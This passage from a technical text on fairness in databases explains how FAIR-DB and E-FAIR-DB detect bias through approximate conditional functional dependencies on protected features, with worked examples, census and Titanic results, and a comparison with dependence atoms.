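Liu and colleagues prove that finding the smallest deletion under such requirements is NP-hard, even for one dependency, if the number of groups can grow with the table. If the number of groups is fixed, their algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the upper bound they prove on its running time grows with the eighth power of the number of rows for two groups and the eleventh power for three.

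### FAIR-DB and E-FAIR-DB

Researchers can also look for discrimination directly by including protected features in approximate dependencies. In *FAIR-DB*, Azzalini, Criscuolo and Tanca search a table for rules such as "if sex is female, then income is at most 50,000 dollars". They call these rules approximate conditional functional dependencies, "conditional" because each rule applies to particular values and "approximate" because it allows exceptions.

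Each rule has two basic measures. Its support is the share of all rows that match both the condition and the outcome. Its confidence is the share of rows matching the condition that also match the outcome. FAIR-DB keeps rules that mention a protected feature and the outcome of interest, and whose support and confidence are high enough. It then calculates

Difference = confidence of the rule − confidence of the same rule without its protected features.

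For example, the rule "if female with a high income and arrears, then refused" matches only applicant 4. Its support is 1/8 and its confidence is 1. Without the condition on sex, the rule also matches applicant 3 and its confidence falls to 1/2, so the Difference is 1/2. A related measure, P-Difference, leaves out one protected feature at a time, which helps when a rule includes both sex and race.

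In US census data on 30,169 people, the program found 118 dependencies. Of these, 84 passed the filter and 17 had a large enough Difference. Three of them were:

| Condition for an income of at most 50,000 dollars | Support | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Born in a country classed as Hispanic | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Female | 0.287 | 0.135 |
| Black | 0.081 | 0.119 |

The user then chooses the rules that seem most relevant. The 15 rules chosen here covered 44 per cent of the people, with an average Difference of 0.16. In data on 891 Titanic passengers, with sex and ticket class as the protected features, the chosen rules covered 74 per cent, with an average Difference of 0.35. Men and third-class passengers fared worst. These figures depend heavily on which rules the user chooses. In a later analysis of the Titanic data, seven chosen rules covered 86 per cent of the passengers.

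The size of a group also affects the Difference, because the comparison includes the group itself. If a group makes up a share s of the people who match the rest of the condition, the Difference is (1 − s) times the gap between the group and the others who match. A gap of 20 percentage points gives a Difference of 0.18 if the group makes up 10 per cent of these people, but only 0.04 if it makes up 80 per cent.

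Azzalini, Criscuolo and Tanca (2022), in *E-FAIR-DB*, add a repair step that looks for the smallest amount of data to add or remove to reduce the bias. For the Titanic data, the program added 223 invented male survivors, after which it no longer found any of the chosen rules. Such a repair does not make a dependence atom true. If we add an approved woman to the cell of applicants 3 and 4, the Difference for refused women falls from 1/2 to 1/6, but the cell still contains both approvals and a refusal.

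FAIR-DB measures whether membership of a group makes an outcome more likely, whereas the atom tests whether the permitted features determine the decision. A bank that tosses a coin for every applicant violates the atom badly, but FAIR-DB would find almost no Difference between men and women in a large table. A bank that approves exactly the high earners, who make up 60 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, satisfies the atom that permits only income. But if there are equally many men and women, the rule "if female, then refused" has a confidence of 70 per cent, while 55 per cent of all applicants are refused, so its Difference is 0.15. If the rule's condition also includes income, the Difference is zero.

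A search for common rules can also miss the bank with ten cells. Minority membership alone has a Difference of zero because both groups have the same approval rate. Within a cell where the bank approves the majority, the rule that it refuses minority members has a Difference of 0.95 but covers only five of the 1,000 applicants, so a minimum support of 1 per cent would exclude it. Azzalini and colleagues leave rules with high confidence and low support to future work.
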